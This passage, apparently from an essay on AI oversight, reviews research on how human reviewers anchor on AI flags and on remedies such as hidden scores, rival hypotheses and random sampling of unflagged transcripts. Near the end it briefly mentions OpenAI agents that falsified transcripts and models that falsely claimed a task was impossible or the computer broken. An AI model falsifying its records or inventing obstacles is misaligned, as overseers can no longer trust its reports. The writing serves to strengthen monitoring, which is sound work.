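Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's flags followed the AI less and agreed with each other less. With only eight people in one group, the drop from 71% to 65% could easily be chance. Comparing findings just above and below the 60% cutoff for flagging gives firmer evidence, because a finding that the AI rates at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%, but only the first gets a flag. At the cutoff, the share of findings reported jumped by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the flags from the start, and by 11 points among those who answered first. The flags had little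 extra influence on findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because everyone looked at those more carefully.

The first pass also made the AI less useful. After seeing its answers, the eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 decisions, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was 94% accurate, and the accuracy figures imply that it was right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. The first pass therefore made the radiologists less likely to adopt the AI's correct answers as well as its mistakes, much as the late lists of diagnoses hardly improved GPs' answers.

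That may matter less in a search, because an overseer who gets a late lead only has to look in one more place, while a radiologist who accepts a late correction has to withdraw an answer. The experiment can't settle this, because every radiologist had to answer the same 33 questions about every image. The questions kept them from forgetting a type of finding, which is the main danger for an overseer without such a list.

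Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image, though individual times varied a great deal, so the usual objection that a first pass takes longer did not hold here. But those who answered first found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

People don't always stick to their own answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants' final estimates of a percentage were about halfway between their own independent estimates and the AI's. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether that made their own better or worse. Moving halfway is sensible if both estimates are equally good, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. It may be easier to adjust a number than to reverse a yes or a no.

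Developers don't seem to want a first pass much. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten people at the Swedish company WirelessCar each reviewed two real code changes. For one change, an AI supplied a summary and a list of possible problems at the start, and for the other it answered only when asked. The researchers designed the second mode partly because of the earlier finding that an AI review can draw people away from other parts of the code.

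Most participants in the study by Aðalsteinsson and colleagues preferred to have the AI's review at the start, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask for help when they knew the code well. One software engineer worried about missing other problems while concentrating on the AI's suggestions, and proposed a compromise in which the AI summarises what the code does, the reviewer looks for problems, and the reviewer then asks the AI whether there are any more. Reviewers would still get help understanding the code, but would search it before seeing the AI's leads. The researchers did not count the defects that people found, so the study can't show which order works best. The participants' preferences suggest that reviewers won't search unaided first on the code they know least about unless someone requires it.

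### Restricting what the examiner sees

Forensic scientists have a stricter procedure, called sequential unmasking. An examiner needs to see both a crime-scene fingerprint and a suspect's to compare them, but analyses and documents the crime-scene print first. This order is meant to keep the suspect's print from influencing how the examiner interprets the evidence.

The original version let examiners change their first analysis as much as they liked, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, argued with several colleagues that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, limits later changes. They suggested several ways to do this:

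- The laboratory can cap the number of changes.
- It can let examiners add details but not remove any.
- It can have examiners state how confident they are in each detail at the start. A change to a confident judgement would then require a blind review by another examiner, or the laboratory could forbid it.

In the Mayfield case, a rule against removing details would have preserved the FBI examiner's original seven points but let him add five false ones, whereas a cap on all changes would have stopped him sooner. *Biased and Biasing* quotes an account of how the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on working in this order, at least partly because of the error.

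An overseer of AI systems can do the equivalent by reading a transcript and writing down what seems wrong with it before seeing the AI's score or summary. This only works if some of the transcripts are unflagged, because otherwise the overseer knows before reading that each one was flagged. An organisation could mix fifteen flagged transcripts with fifteen random ones and hide the scores. The overseer would then read half as many flagged transcripts, and somebody else would have to prepare the folder.

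There is good evidence for the problem that unmasking addresses. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their previous judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In the paper's own experiment, randomly assigned similarity scores swayed people's judgements of faces. This is a reason to hide scores, although the fingerprint examiners in Dror and Wertheim's study responded to a candidate's position on the list, not to the score.

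The evidence for the remedy is weaker. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, most with no experience of the task, to assess the risk that a fictitious man convicted of rape would reoffend. Participants filled in a standard risk scale, learned that it rated his risk as below average, and said how closely their own assessment would follow it. One group saw only the facts the scale required. A second also saw irrelevant facts from the beginning, and a third saw them after filling in the scale.

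The irrelevant facts pulled people away from the scale's result, and delaying them did not help. The data were about six times as likely if the delay made no difference as if it helped. But the third group still saw the facts before making its final assessment, so the result counts only against delaying irrelevant information. The group that never saw the facts did better. Similarly, an overseer who reads a transcript before seeing the AI's score may get little protection from doing so unless they also rate the transcript's severity before seeing the score.

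Oberlader and Verschuere tested only the order of information, but full unmasking procedures include other safeguards. In September 2025 the fingerprint subcommittee of OSAC (2025), a US body that develops forensic standards, still listed the effects of contextual information as needing research. It expected the results to support specific recommendations on sequential unmasking.

### Rival hypotheses

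Overseers can also try to argue against a lead. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston showed studies of whether the death penalty deters murder to people with strong views on it. Asking them to be fair did not stop them from favouring research that agreed with them. They were fairer when asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer had car experts value a used car after hearing a suggested price. The suggestion had less effect on experts who first gave reasons why it might be wrong.

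Asking people to "consider the opposite" takes little effort and improves their judgement, but I doubt that it does much to widen their search. If the hypothesis is that a model recommends bottled water too often, the opposite is that it doesn't, and thinking hard about that won't lead anyone to check whether the model also sabotages code.

Richards Heuer developed analysis of competing hypotheses at the CIA for intelligence analysts, who often have to explain ambiguous evidence. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst then prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well gets no weight, even if it looks striking, because it doesn't help the analyst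 choose between them.

Tests of the method have been disappointing. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced confirmation bias only in people without professional experience of analysis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to be taught the method or not. Those who were taught it did not follow all the steps. The evidence that it reduced their confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

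The table also can't supply a hypothesis that nobody has listed. If an AI fills in the top row, the table becomes another fault tree with missing branches, and completing it carefully could make those branches even harder to notice. Overseers would do better to write their own hypotheses first and then ask the AI to add to them.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option without necessarily recommending one. Miller imagines two friends, both with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster, yet most decision tools work the way Bluster does. Evaluative AI takes time, so Miller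 suggests it for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a tool. It measures how strongly a piece of evidence x supports a hypothesis h:

weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Suppose that 60% of sycophantic models abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and 20% of other models do (the figures are invented). If a model abandons its answer, the evidence for sycophancy has weight log (0.6 / 0.2), or log 3. If it keeps its answer, the weight is log (0.4 / 0.8), which is negative and counts against sycophancy. If the pieces of evidence are independent, we can add their weights.

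In two experiments, members of the public used six facts about a house to judge whether its price was low, medium or high. Some saw an AI's answer with the evidence for it, some saw that evidence without the answer, and some saw evidence for and against all three prices. The last group made the most accurate decisions. They were less likely to make the AI's mistakes than people who saw its answer, but slightly more likely to choose a different price when the AI was right.

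This is encouraging, but the three prices covered every possibility, so nobody had to come up with other options. Le and colleagues also found that people who saw evidence for every option relied more on that evidence and less on their own background knowledge. An overseer who does that will miss whatever the AI's evidence leaves out. Evidence against a hypothesis is still valuable, because a chatbot that gives only examples that fit what people already suspect can make them confident of a wrong rule, as in the number game.

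### Making people do more work

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting people so that they think before accepting an answer. The researchers showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. It was right about the main ingredient 75% of the time.

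Some people saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to click for it, wait 30 seconds or give their own answer first.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right one when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

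This experiment is relevant to search because the AI's mistakes were all omissions. The AI left the worst ingredient off its list, although people could still see it in the picture. People picked out that ingredient about half the time when working unaided, but almost never when they had the incomplete list. Forcing them to put in effort recovered nearly half of that loss but didn't improve accuracy overall.

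The three kinds of forced effort did not differ significantly, so the results give no sign that answering first works better than a short wait. People found the system more complex with forced effort, and they tended to like and trust the AI less in the conditions where they coped best with its mistakes. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

Extra work can also backfire. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves and planted errors in some. Half of the participants only had to say whether each figure was right, while the others also had to correct any they marked wrong.

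People who had to enter corrections rejected fewer figures. They missed more real errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was similar, at 68% against 66% for the others. The difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. Equal accuracy could still mean worse oversight, because missing a dangerous fault usually does more harm than checking a harmless transcript twice.

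The difference between these experiments is probably which choice takes effort. In the second, only rejecting the AI's answer took work. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) made both choices take work. Students wrote a proposal for a data analysis and received eight AI suggestions. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited invented references. Some students just accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others had to write a reason for either choice.

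In a comparison of 129 students in one course, those who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while those who didn't accepted 65%. The students who gave reasons accepted sound suggestions at least as often as the others (86% compared with 81%). Many of the reasons were superficial, so the requirement may have worked partly by slowing people down.

A review tool should make it as much work to accept a lead as to dismiss one. Many tools make accepting easier. If an overseer can confirm a flagged failure with one click but has to write a paragraph to dismiss it, the tool will collect a lot of confirmed failures. Even a well-designed requirement for effort could narrow the search while improving every judgement, because someone who spends twice as long on each flagged transcript has less time for the unflagged ones.

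### Reading what the AI did not flag

The most direct remedy is a check that lawyers use in large lawsuits, where they may have to find every relevant document among millions. Software ranks the documents, and the lawyers stop reading at some point on the list. Before they discard the rest, they can draw a random sample from it and count the relevant documents. Lawyers call this an elusion test because it estimates "elusion", the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

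Suppose that a tool has left 100,000 transcripts unflagged, and an overseer reads 300 of them at random and finds no problem. If a share p of the unflagged transcripts contain one, the chance of a clean sample of n transcripts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

Even if a sample of 300 contains no problems, the full set could still contain about 1,000. The highest problem rate compatible with a clean sample is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

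| Unflagged transcripts read, no problem found | Upper bound | Problems that could remain among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

A search can also miss most of the problems even when the rate of problems among unflagged transcripts is low. If the flagged transcripts contained 200 problems and the unflagged ones contain 1,000, the flagged transcripts included only one problem in six, even though 99% of the unflagged transcripts are fine.

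The bound is a worst case, and the true number may be far lower. The test is a poor way to find rare disasters. If ten of the 100,000 transcripts show something dangerous, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including any of them. The test is much better at finding a common kind of problem that the tool can't detect. Even one hit suggests that there are a few hundred more and gives the overseer an example of what to look for. Unlike capture-recapture, the test doesn't require two reviewers to search independently.

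All of this assumes that the reader recognises every problem they see. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82% of simple number-copying errors, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. If a reader notices a share r of the problems, the bound becomes roughly 3 / (n × r). At 31%, finding no problems in a sample of 300 would be compatible with up to about 3,200 problems instead of 1,000.

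Sometimes r is close to zero. A person who opened one of the transcripts that OpenAI's agents had falsified might have seen an ordinary command and moved on. Reading more transcripts at random wouldn't fix this, so the overseer needs other evidence, such as a separate record of which commands the computer ran.

Reading the sample also takes time, since 300 transcripts could run to 7,200 pages. A team could spread the work out by reading 30 unflagged transcripts a week for ten weeks, if neither the tool nor the AI system changed much over that period. It could also sample more heavily where misses are likely, such as just below the score at which the tool raises a flag. That should turn up more problems per page, but the team must then weight the results before estimating a total. It also still needs some transcripts from the bottom of the ranking, because a tool that can't recognize a problem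 at all may give it the lowest possible score.

### Advice on reading AI transcripts

Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of the British and American government AI institutes and of METR, recommend several of these procedures in their guide. They advise reading some transcripts by hand before building any automated scanner, a step they say people are often tempted to rush or skip. This works as a first pass if the readers write down what they notice. They also recommend that people who later check the scanner's work not see its verdicts or know what result the researchers expect. If a scanner reports only what it finds, someone should also check a sample of what it didn't flag.

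Dubois and colleagues suggest first giving the scanner a broad request, such as to identify any errors, and narrowing it later. A scanner that sorts transcripts into categories can include an "other" category, with an explanation for each entry. With such a category, the judge that tested the coffee company's ordering agent could have put its complaints about lost carts there instead of under "brand voice", though someone would still have had to read them.

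The guide's example shows why a good score for the scanner isn't enough. After a keyword search for refusals fell short, the researchers built an AI scanner, which matched 99% of a person's labels across four categories. When they reviewed the results, they noticed that some models had given up without refusing, by claiming that an exercise was impossible or that the computer was broken. They then widened their definition to include this. The 99% agreement showed that the scanner applied the original definition as the person did, but that definition missed these cases.

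The guide also suggests running several methods, such as a keyword search and two AI models, and reading the transcripts on which they disagree. Disagreements are a good source of leads because at least one method must be wrong. They can't reveal a problem that all the methods miss, so they don't replace the random sample.

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people know about this work comes from informal experiments and anecdotes. I know of no controlled experiment showing that a first pass, hidden scores, a table of rival hypotheses or an "other" category made people auditing an AI system search more widely. In the closest tests, on emissions figures and student proposals, people checked AI answers one at a time, so they did not choose where to look.

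Sampling material outside the suggested leads has the best practical record. Investigators at OpenAI learned from a random sample of the agents' messages how little of the attack their transcripts covered, and people who reviewed all of the coffee agent's conversations found defects that the automatic check had passed. Neither case had a comparison group, but one is hardly necessary when a sample turns up a problem that had been missed.

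Existing data may be enough for an initial test of the independent first pass. About half of the students in the study by Park and colleagues worked alone before they got AI help. Comparing their assisted sessions with the other students' would show whether those who had searched alone first went on to use more of their own ideas, though they would also have had twelve more minutes of practice.
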